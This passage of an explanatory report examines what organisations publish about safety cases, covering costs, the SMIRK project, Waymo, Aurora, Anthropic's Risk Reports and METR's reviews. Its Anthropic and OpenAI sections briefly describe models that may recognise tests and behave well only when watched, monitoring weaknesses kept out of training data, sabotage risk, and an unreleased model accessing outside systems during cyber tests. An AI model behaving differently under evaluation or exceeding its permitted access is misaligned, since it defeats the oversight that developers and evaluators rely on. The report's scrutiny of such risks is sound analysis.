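This is the best evidence that liability affects what teams publish, but it comes from one project and from the researchers' account of the talks. It also involves two risks, because the team released working software with the safety case. The companies may have been more afraid of someone installing the software in a car than of someone reading the argument, and the disclaimers mostly address the software.

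### Withholding parts instead of the whole

Confidentiality, security and liability each affect some parts of a safety case more than others. The table shows how they apply to the invented hospital cart, which now has a remote connection.

| Part of the case | Main reason to withhold it | Who would probably decide | What readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, speed limit and assumption about doorways | Liability, if the assumption proves wrong | Management and lawyers | The argument itself |
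| Design of the detector | Confidentiality | The manufacturer or its supplier | Clues to why the detector misses people |
| The 5,000 corridor images | Confidentiality, and privacy | The manufacturer and the hospital | The chance to recount the misses |
| Miss rate for wheelchair users | Liability | Management and lawyers | A known residual risk |
| Results of security tests on the remote connection | Security | Security staff | Evidence that outsiders can't take control of the cart |
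| Name of the manager who accepted the risks | Liability | Management and lawyers | Little, if the manager's role and qualifications are public |

The manufacturer could withhold the images, the design, the security tests and the manager's name and still publish an argument worth reading, but leaving out the miss rate for wheelchair users would mislead readers into assuming that the overall figure of 99.4% applied to everyone. Liability is a poor reason for withholding parts of the case, even though it may worry companies most, because the parts that are most embarrassing in court are often the ones that users most need to know about.

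Separating the parts takes some care, because if the manufacturer published the security tests that the cart passed and left the others blank, attackers would know where to look. It would have to withhold all the test results or wait to publish them until it had fixed the weaknesses.

Withholding a safety case also hides any weak reasoning in it. Diemert and colleagues note that people who write assurance cases tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and that this bias has contributed to severe accidents. Seven of the 19 practitioners they interviewed saw problems with safety culture as a barrier to checking whether a case deserves confidence. Some organisations avoid checking because it takes effort and may reveal problems that take even more effort to solve. Outside readers have no such reason to avoid checking, and can find gaps like the missing requirement in the QCar case.

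A regulator or an independent assessor could find such mistakes by reading the full case in confidence. For a case about misuse, this may be better than publication. But other developers learn nothing from a confidential review and may make the same mistakes. Sandhaus and colleagues point to aviation, where competing companies learn from each other's incidents through reporting systems that avoid punishing those who report. A similar system for safety cases would have to protect companies that are honest about residual risks.

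Some companies may never have considered publishing a case. Twelve participants in the workshop at the truck maker suggested the thirteen uses that Mohamad's experts ranked. These ranged from convincing customers to guiding software developers on later projects, but none was to publish the full case for people outside the company to study.

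## What it costs to build, publish and maintain one

An organisation willing to publish a safety case still has to pay for it. Sivakumar blames the shortage of complete cases on the labour of building them, and that cost helps explain why a university group has no case of its own to share. A company whose regulator demands a case has to pay for that labour whether or not it publishes, so the cost can't explain why a manufacturer keeps a finished case private. The manufacturer also has to consider the cost of preparing the case for outsiders and of keeping it available and usable afterwards.

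### Building

The best-known indication of size is the 500-page air-traffic control case, which has 400 referenced documents. Sivakumar takes this figure from *A Survey of Tool-supported Assurance Case Assessment Techniques* (Maksimov, Kokaly and Chechik, 2019), but its original source is uncertain. It may be *Safety Case Development as an Information Modelling Problem* (Lewis, 2009), which discusses the difficulty of managing large, document-based cases for air-traffic control, though the shared subject is the only evidence for this. Sivakumar doesn't name the system, so a reader can't tell how old the figure is or whether such a case is typical.

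Page counts are also a poor measure of work. An engineer might spend a month running a brake test and an hour describing it, so the 400 documents probably took far more work than the 500 pages. It is easier to establish that costs are rising than how high they are. *Safety Case Development*, a paper on industrial practice, describes cases as increasingly costly to produce because systems are becoming more complex and certification standards more demanding.

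Borg and colleagues spent two years on SMIRK, a project covering one ML component that works only on simulated country roads. They list ten authors, so the total would be twenty person-years if all ten had worked on it full time. The real figure is probably much lower, since people in joint projects usually have other work, but they don't report hours. The two years also include building SMIRK itself, so the effort spent on the safety case alone is unknown.

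In other ways, two years is too low an estimate for a real product. Some of the partners had worked together on earlier projects, and the team limited the case to the new problems that machine learning creates. *SMIRK*, the public code repository managed by the Swedish research institute RISE, comes with the assumption that the rest of the development satisfies the car-safety standard ISO 26262. A manufacturer would have to do that work and show the evidence.

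Some of the effort went into the formal inspections of SMIRK's two specifications. For each one, the reviewers read the whole text individually, then met the lead authors two weeks after starting and went through all of it again. The authors then revised the text, and the reviewers who had raised problems checked the corrections. The team estimated how many problems were still undiscovered with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The two lists contain 25 different problems, so about five are still undiscovered.

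The team also spent substantial time agreeing on what its test results meant. For example, the detection of a real pedestrian can count as a false positive if the box drawn around the person fits badly. Newcomers found this baffling, and Borg and colleagues expect other teams to need internal training too.

Such expertise is scarce. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people with experience in fields such as cars, railways, aircraft and medical devices. The participants then rated seven difficulties, all as at least moderately important. The highest-rated was finding one's way around a large case, followed by keeping the case up to date as the software changes, and then by having the skill to write a convincing argument. Participants blamed weak tools, and also development processes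 that treat the safety case as a separate job. Seven of the nine advised teams to start the case early and update it often.

Secrecy makes the shortage of skills worse. Participants said they see few real cases to learn from because the work is sensitive, and four wanted the field to share more knowledge, including successful examples. Each organisation that withholds its case therefore makes it slightly more expensive for another organisation to build one.

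Cheng and colleagues did not measure hours or money. Nine of the 45 people they invited volunteered, and those nine may not be typical. Some of the reported averages, such as 3.86 and 3.14 out of 5, are possible with seven answers but not with nine, so two participants probably skipped the ratings.

Better tools could reduce the work of making changes. A list of assurance-case tools on the SCSC website includes NOR-STA, a web application. Its maker says it keeps the full history of an argument and links the argument to evidence stored elsewhere. Those features address some of the complaints, but a list of features doesn't show how many hours a team would save.

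### Publishing

Before releasing a finished case, someone has to read all of it to check for trade secrets, personal data and material that belongs to suppliers. If a reviewer needed two hours for each of the 400 documents in the air-traffic example, the first reading would take 800 hours, or about twenty working weeks. Two hours is a guess, but the reading time grows with the number of documents, and lawyers may want to read them as well.

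The SMIRK team avoided much of this work by developing the system in the open. Borg and colleagues say that starting a public repository under an open-source licence was no problem. Publishing is harder for a company that decides to do it at the end, because deleting a secret from the latest version of a file leaves it in the older versions. The company can remove secrets from the whole history, or it can publish without the history, but then readers can't see how the evidence changed.

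Outsiders also need explanations that insiders don't. The SMIRK repository contains installation instructions, commands for repeating the tests, rules for contributors, a disclaimer and citation instructions. RISE still promises further instructions for reproducing the results on the repository's front page, though it may have written them without updating the page. The journal article by Borg and colleagues is 69 pages long (pp. 335–403) and still refers readers to the repository for the full test reports.

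Everyone who owns part of the release must agree to its licence. SMIRK's code is under the GPL-3.0 licence, which lets people use and change it but requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the source code on the same terms. A company might accept those terms for a demonstrator but not for its own product.

Researchers get some credit for this work, mainly by publishing papers about the release. The SMIRK project produced the long article and a short paper about the software, and the team asks users of the repository to cite whichever fits their use. But a team can write up a release only once. Answering users' questions or moving the files to a new server three years later is unlikely to produce another paper, so researchers who need publications to get their next job have little reason to do it.

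Visible use of SMIRK is also modest. An outside index of research software recorded 16 stars (bookmarks by interested users) and four forks (copies made for further work). These numbers don't count people who read or download the case without starring or forking it. Sivakumar, for instance, used SMIRK as one of two models for the QCar safety case. Still, a manager deciding whether to pay for another year of upkeep would probably look at numbers like these.

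### Maintaining

The first maintenance problem was where to store the images. SMIRK's data set takes up 185 GB, but GitHub, which hosts the 49.3 MB code repository, strongly recommends keeping repositories below 5 GB.

No project partner volunteered to host the data set for the long term. A host has to control access, make backups and pay for downloads, and above all keep doing so with no agreed end. A hundred complete downloads would come to 18.5 terabytes. Disk space can't have been the main obstacle, because the data set is 185 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop. The team eventually approached AI Sweden, a national non-profit organisation, which agreed to host it after slow negotiations. Borg and colleagues describe this as lucky.

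Research grants usually fund projects with an end date. When a project ends, its researchers move to other funded work, even if people have just begun to use the results. Upkeep then depends on individual enthusiasts, who also change jobs. The SMIRK article's first author, Markus Borg, worked at RISE when it was written, but the repository's citation file lists the software company CodeScene as Borg's employer.

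To try to prepare for this, the team aligned SMIRK's goals with RISE's long-term research plans before development began, and later named the RISE unit responsible for the system. Users can ask that unit for help after the original researchers have left, but the unit may not have the money to respond.

A company with a product in service has to update its safety case anyway when the product changes, so the extra cost of maintaining a public version is preparing each update for publication. Such companies are therefore best able to keep a public case up to date, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep it private. Research groups do publish demonstrators, but nobody is obliged to maintain them.

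### Is SMIRK still available?

Borg and colleagues wrote that time would tell whether their preparations were enough. The answer in 2026 is only partly known.

| Part of the release | Last known state | What readers lose if it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Code, trained model and full test reports | Public when the outside index last checked, with no code changes for more than two years | The running system and the detailed results; the journal article would remain |
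| 185 GB of labelled images | Hosted by AI Sweden when the article appeared; present state unconfirmed | The chance to repeat the original tests of the model |
| ESI Pro-SiVIC, the simulator | In use during the project; present state unconfirmed | The braking tests and the means to generate new images |

The index had not refreshed its copy of the repository for ten months, so even the code in the first row may no longer be online. Anyone planning a study around SMIRK should first try to obtain all three parts. The simulator may be the hardest to replace, because it is another company's product and SMIRK's developers can't simply upload it elsewhere.

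Software can also stop working while its files remain online. SMIRK needs Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023, and its lock file fixes 110 other packages at particular versions. Fixing the versions helps users reproduce the original results, but old packages may not run on new computers. Anyone who updates them would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the results had changed.

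### What reuse and automation can save

Suppose the maker of the hospital cart wants to run the same cart in Building B. It can reuse the structure of the argument, the requirements and, if the floors are similar, probably the brake tests. It has to collect new corridor images and test the detector on them. Someone must also visit the building to check the assumption about doorways, because people there may step out closer to the cart. The second safety case costs less than the first, but most of the savings are in writing and planning.

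SMIRK's history fits this pattern. The team adapted most of its requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian detection and took its architecture from an existing research system. It also copied that system's rule of reacting when a collision is less than four seconds away. The team confirmed the four-second threshold during a research stay in Luxembourg, then calculated braking distances at different speeds to check that it suited SMIRK. Borg and colleagues expect that SMIRK's own requirements would carry over to a real vehicle, while the work on data and deployment would change the most. They have not tested this, but if they are right, the expensive parts have to be redone for every new system.

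Hosting costs also recur, although organisations could share them. One archive holding data for fifty safety cases would need one backup system and one team to run it, though each project would still have to document its own files.

Language models might reduce the work of drafting. Sivakumar asked GPT-4 to generate safety cases and compared them with three from the literature, scoring how similar they were and how reasonable they seemed. Neither score measures effort. A plausible draft could save an engineer several days, but checking every claim and correcting the bad ones could take longer than the draft saved. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so the experiment is weak evidence about today's tools.

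Researchers could measure how much time a language model saves by giving comparable teams the same system, letting only some of them use the model, and counting the hours until an independent reviewer accepts each argument. The count would have to include time spent correcting the model's mistakes. Even if the model greatly reduced the time spent on the argument, most of the total work might remain. In the SMIRK article, the argument fits in an appendix, and most of the main text describes the requirements, images, model and tests behind it. Tools that write test scripts or generate images could reduce that work too, but researchers would have to measure their effect separately.

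## What vehicle makers and AI laboratories publish instead

Companies that keep their safety cases private still publish a lot about safety. Waymo and Aurora, which run driverless vehicles on American roads, have explained how they build a safety case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes long reports on the risks those models pose. All three companies write about systems in real use, whereas researchers mostly write about simulators and model cars. But outsiders can't trace every claim in these documents to evidence, and the companies differ in how much they leave out and who else has seen the omitted material.

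### Self-driving vehicles

In March 2023, Waymo published a framework for developing a safety case but, as The Verge Today pointed out, not the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) takes "absence of unreasonable risk" as the goal and explains how Waymo arrives at acceptance criteria, the conditions a vehicle has to meet before release. For hazards that come from the car's behaviour, the paper considers how severe a collision could be and what role the car played in the conflict, such as whether it caused the danger or had to respond to it.

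Waymo (2025) went further that June by naming the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether its driving software is ready for the road. Each criterion also feeds into a broader safety case with more evidence about process and performance, according to the passages from Waymo in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). A reader can ask whether the criteria leave anything out, but can't check whether a particular release met them. The hospital cart's maker would be doing the same if it announced that it tests the detector before every launch but didn't mention the 28 people the detector missed. Waymo's papers are therefore at level 1 (a method).

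The German testing company TÜV SÜD has seen more than the public has. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing its safety case programme and its remote assistance, in which staff send the cars information from a distance. According to EVMagz, the auditors used a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. Both cover how a company should build and assess a case. A company could follow them and still support an important claim with a weak test, so the audit is better evidence of a working process than of safe cars in a particular city.

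Waymo also publishes crash data, which bear directly on whether its cars are safe. It says its robotaxis have 92% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or worse than human drivers do. The journalist Andrew J. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Even complete data couldn't replace a safety case, because they describe earlier software on streets where Waymo already drives. Before the cars carry passengers in a new city, a safety case has to support the claim that they will be safe there.

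Aurora (2021), which makes self-driving trucks, published the first version of its Safety Case Framework for both trucks and passenger vehicles. The framework covers the whole company and every phase from design to decommissioning, and Aurora uses it for test vehicles with a person on board as well as for driverless ones. Aurora explains that the evidence for a claim can be as modest as an informal internal audit report confirming that staff follow the company's processes. The published framework is level 2 (a template), so readers can look for missing claims but learn nothing about a particular truck.

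Aurora published facts about its own trucks before launching a driverless service between Dallas and Houston. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the company's operational design domain, fault detection, testing, release decisions and cybersecurity. The document is 75 pages long, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*. It resembles the safety case report that the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes from the case itself. Aurora also committed to "closing" its safety case before the launch, which roughly means completing the evidence for its claims. The report outlines that work but omits the evidence, so it comes near level 3 (a filled-in argument without its evidence).

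In June 2026, Aurora announced an outside report on its system by Edge Case, a safety engineering firm. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora discloses this in the announcement and says he has no part in choosing projects or in reviewing or influencing the reports' contents. That helps, but a firm without such a tie would be a more convincing reviewer.

Aurora says that for years it was the only company to have published its own framework, and Waymo says no other self-driving company had shared as much detail about its safety processes. If they are right, publishing even at levels 1 and 2 is unusual in this industry. Motional, which is developing a robotaxi service, describes its technology and safety principles in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026), which is also at level 1.

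### Risk reports and system cards

Anthropic comes closer to publishing a filled-in argument. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, introduced Risk Reports in February 2026. The company now has to publish these every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Each report sets out the threats, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the reasons for accepting it.

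The policy also describes when a developer should make "a strong argument" that it has contained a risk, which is close to asking for a safety case. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, which means AI systems acting on goals their developers didn't intend, has eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each sub-claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

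Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose two checks each miss a hidden problem one time in ten. Both will miss it one time in a hundred if they fail independently, but one time in ten if the same flaw defeats both. Anthropic lists one possible shared flaw among its limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass the current assessment, and earlier models could have passed theirs in the same way. That would weaken both the first and fourth sub-claims. A reader can raise this objection from the structure of the argument alone, as with the missing requirement in the QCar case.

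Anthropic also published facts that embarrassed it. Its August report revealed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also gave itself a worse safety verdict than in February. A company that redacted only to protect its reputation would probably have cut both facts.

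Anthropic's report still differs from a conventional safety case, which is tied to a particular context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The report covers several models and a huge range of uses, and concludes with a level of risk for each threat. Readers therefore can't match a claim to a setting the way they could with the hospital cart and Building A.

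AI companies also publish a system card with most major models, which describes the model and reports test results. These results can stop being enough to show that a model is below a capability threshold. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that it was getting harder to rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so took judgements that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The company therefore wrote a separate report arguing that the risk of sabotage by the model was low. Like the delivery-vehicle example by Imrie and colleagues, a system card has more evidence than a framework but less of an argument.

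OpenAI's main public documents of this kind are frameworks. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit new laws (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions. Such rules can go out of date quickly. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

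| Document | What the public gets | What stays private | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's framework and twelve criteria | How Waymo decides that a release is ready | The safety case and its evidence | 1 |
| Aurora's Safety Case Framework | A reusable set of claims | Everything about a particular vehicle | 2 |
| Aurora's Driverless Safety Report | A description of the trucks and how Aurora tests them | The evidence behind the description | Near 3 |
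| Motional's self-assessment | Safety principles and a description of the technology | The supporting evidence | 1 |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | Numbered claims, reasoning and some results | Redacted passages, internal data and unreleased models | 3, with some evidence |
| AI system cards | Test results for a model | Much of the argument and underlying data | Results, not a full case |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Processes for assessing and managing risk | The evidence about particular models | 1 |

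### Following one claim: has progress doubled?

In its August report, Anthropic also claims that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. Rodriguez explains the concern behind this claim in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If AI helps build its successor, the successor arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the next one, so people have less and less time to check each model.

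Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines the threshold as twice the normal rate of progress in AI capabilities, or two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). Progress is compared with both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling.

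In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

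METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, received the private version. From the figures in it, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording may have been literally correct, but readers were unlikely to guess from it how close the estimate was to the threshold.

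In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so models can cross it while catastrophic risk is still low.

METR also spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, which took its investigation into October. Benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval runs from well below 2 to well above it, so these scores alone don't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. They also cover a later period than the August report, so they don't prove the company was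 wrong in July.

Readers can't fully check the 1.9 figure because the calculation includes unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Those are also the models that make the acceleration clear. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that those couldn't explain why it had lasted. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.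 Whether this crosses a threshold of 2 depends on whether one counts all the acceleration or only AI's share. Anthropic's definition counts all of it, provided AI plausibly caused a substantial part. But most of the reasoning behind the 80% is private, so readers can't tell whether 50% or 95% would fit the evidence just as well.

The staff estimates that did become public are little help. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about twelve times as productive. If that were accurate, little of the extra productivity would be turning into faster progress. But people may just be bad at estimating their own productivity.

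### Who gets to read the rest

Anthropic's policy gives four main grounds for redacting a Risk Report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list isn't exhaustive, but Anthropic has to acknowledge each redaction and tries to explain it briefly. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), the company withheld details of certain weaknesses in its internal monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This reason is specific to AI, because the models being monitored could otherwise learn about the weaknesses.

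Anthropic cut much more from METR's account of its own investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

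Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

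This argument is serious because a method for speeding up AI research is useful to anyone with enough computers. But safety and commercial interest are both reasons to cut the same passages, so an outsider can't tell which one decided the cuts. The argument also applies better to METR's evidence than to the wording of the August report. A competitor who reads "just under 2, and plausibly above it" learns roughly how fast Anthropic is moving but very little about how to catch up.

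Critics disagree about how much the missing evidence matters. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence for it. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the findings but regrets the loss of METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which might show whether the acceleration will continue. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than its official review and, after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

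METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more serious, because a second group might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, and the public can't examine it. A trusted reviewer's summary would lose little if the evidence pointed clearly one way.

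Some outside reviews leave out less. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report covered the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies, and evidence of that kind may be easier to publish than evidence of what makes research faster.

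Outside review can also happen before a report is final. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report using five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, 2026). It published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

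Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that its models are still below the threshold, the rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that conclusion.

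Another safeguard is that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version hides too much. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report, and he thought it should next time. Anthropic invited METR anyway, but the invitation was voluntary and the company can decide not to repeat it.

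Anthropic has since agreed to give METR regular access. Six METR employees are to get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except to user data, legal matters and the models' architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but it can demand redactions in a limited set of categories agreed in advance. Fixed categories should make it harder to remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing, although a category such as "confidential information" could still cover many passages.

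### What the law requires

California requires large AI developers to publish some of this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Developers must publish a yearly framework explaining how they identify, reduce and manage catastrophic risks, according to AESOP Academy (2026). This framework is level 1. The Act also calls for a public report with each new frontier model, in which large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

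SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and it exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The law would therefore give the state some information about Anthropic's unreleased models, but it wouldn't give the public the evidence missing from METR's assessment.

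The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more heavily on confidential reporting. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter give their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore receive something close to level 4, while the public gets level 1 or a little more.

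Rules for vehicles also separate approval from publication. In the UK, the government authorises self-driving vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, so a manufacturer has to satisfy officials, which doesn't in itself make its evidence public. In California, after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had allowed Waymo to operate in more areas, the company publicly filed an application for approval of its January 2026 Passenger Safety Plan. Readers can inspect that application, but the plan is about protecting passengers and isn't the safety case for the whole driving system.

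The most informative documents from AI companies go beyond these duties. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that exceed current legal requirements. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

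Voluntary rules are also easier to change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as the one that let the Trust request outside reviews, while others altered the claims themselves. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous Risk Report, so anyone comparing the two reports must first check whether "below the threshold" means the same thing in both.

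In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. Such requirements could make risk assessments harder to abandon or redefine, but outsiders could check the assessments only if the evidence were also published, not just shown to a regulator.

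## Sharing argument patterns and templates without the evidence

An organisation that won't publish its evidence could still share its reasoning. An argument pattern (level 2 on the scale of disclosure) contains no facts about a product, so a manufacturer can release one without exposing its data, suppliers or test failures. Researchers have published dozens of patterns, as well as templates, which usually cover more of a safety case than patterns do.

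### How a pattern is made and filled in

Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, say that patterns come from earlier successful cases. Tim Kelly introduced patterns to safety cases in the 1990s, borrowing the idea from software engineers, who had taken it from the architect Christopher Alexander.

Suppose the maker of the hospital cart has finished safety cases for Buildings A and B. To make a pattern, an engineer compares the two arguments, keeps what they share and replaces the rest with blanks. "Building A" becomes "{operating area}". The separate branches for the detector and the brakes become an instruction to add one branch for each way {vehicle} could hit someone. If one case relied on brake tests and the other on simulation, the pattern lists both as alternatives. GSN has symbols for repeated,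 optional and alternative parts, and a small triangle for a blank that still needs filling in.

Someone with a new vehicle then copies the diagram, makes the choices, fills in each blank with facts and attaches evidence. But the engineer who made the pattern removed the 5,000 corridor images and the 200 brake tests, so the new user can't see how much testing was enough for the original reviewers.

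This method also needs finished cases to start from, and machine learning had hardly any. When Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS in 2021, they said planned case studies would provide more complete examples. Its patterns were therefore proposals for future cases, with little record of success. Older patterns may not have a much better record. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins put "successful" in quotation marks when they describe what patterns preserve, and call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor.

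### Filling in one AMLAS pattern

The AMLAS pattern for ML safety requirements connects what the whole system needs from the ML component to what developers can measure in the model. The table shows the pattern filled in for the hospital cart.

| Part of the pattern | What the developer supplies | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the model satisfies the component's safety requirements | The list of those requirements | The detector finds people within 4 metres |
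| Strategy: translate these into ML requirements | A justification of the translation and of anything it leaves out | Response time depends on the cart's computer, so the case for the whole cart covers it |
| Claim: the ML requirements are valid | Validation results and the reason for choosing that method | Two safety engineers reviewed the requirements |
| Claim: the model satisfies the ML requirements | The model, its data, and arguments that the team managed the data and training properly | The detector and its three sets of images |
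| Sub-claim: performance | Verification results for each requirement | It finds people in 99% of frames |
| Sub-claim: robustness | Verification results for each requirement | It still does so in dim corridors |

Every blank in this argument is filled, but a detector that misses 25 out of 60 wheelchair users could still pass. The pattern helps by requiring a claim about robustness, and Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to consider differences between people as well as in surroundings and equipment. That might lead a careful developer to think of wheelchairs, but a careless developer can still complete the pattern with a requirement that covers only lighting.

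The developer also has to decide how much validation is enough. Hawkins and colleagues set no minimum, so the developer could complete the template with either an afternoon's review by one expert or a month of simulated journeys.

Copying numbers from an example is risky too. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the translation into ML requirements with a car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. One of their sample requirements is an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether anyone is present. If 95% of frames contain nobody, a detector that never reports a person meets that requirement with 95% accuracy. They also warn against relying too heavily on a single measure.

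Another sample requirement is to locate a feature to within five pixels. At a distance of 50 metres, five pixels correspond to 25 centimetres for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, but to 50 centimetres for a camera with half that focal length. A developer who reuses the five-pixel limit with the second camera therefore doubles the permitted error in centimetres.

Users can also inherit simple mistakes. In explaining this pattern, Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to stage 5 for tests of the integrated component, but those tests belong to stage 6.

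### A framework built from 112 studies

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer framework that covers AI systems more broadly, including chatbots and agents. The framework comes from a literature review. Lee, Zhu and colleagues searched four digital libraries, followed citations from nine chosen papers, and kept 112 studies after screening and quality checks. Their rules excluded reviews of other research, but the final list contains several, including the bibliometric analysis by Odu and colleagues. Because the framework is based on published literature, it summarises how researchers write about safety cases, which may differ from how companies build them.

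Lee and colleagues sort claims into three types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system. A constraint-based claim is that the system is safe within set limits, such as one building. A capability-based claim rests on something the system can't or won't do. The framework also has six types of argument, shown here with invented examples for the cart.

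| Type of argument | Reason for believing the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Layers of protection together meet the criteria | The detector and a bumper switch can each stop the cart |
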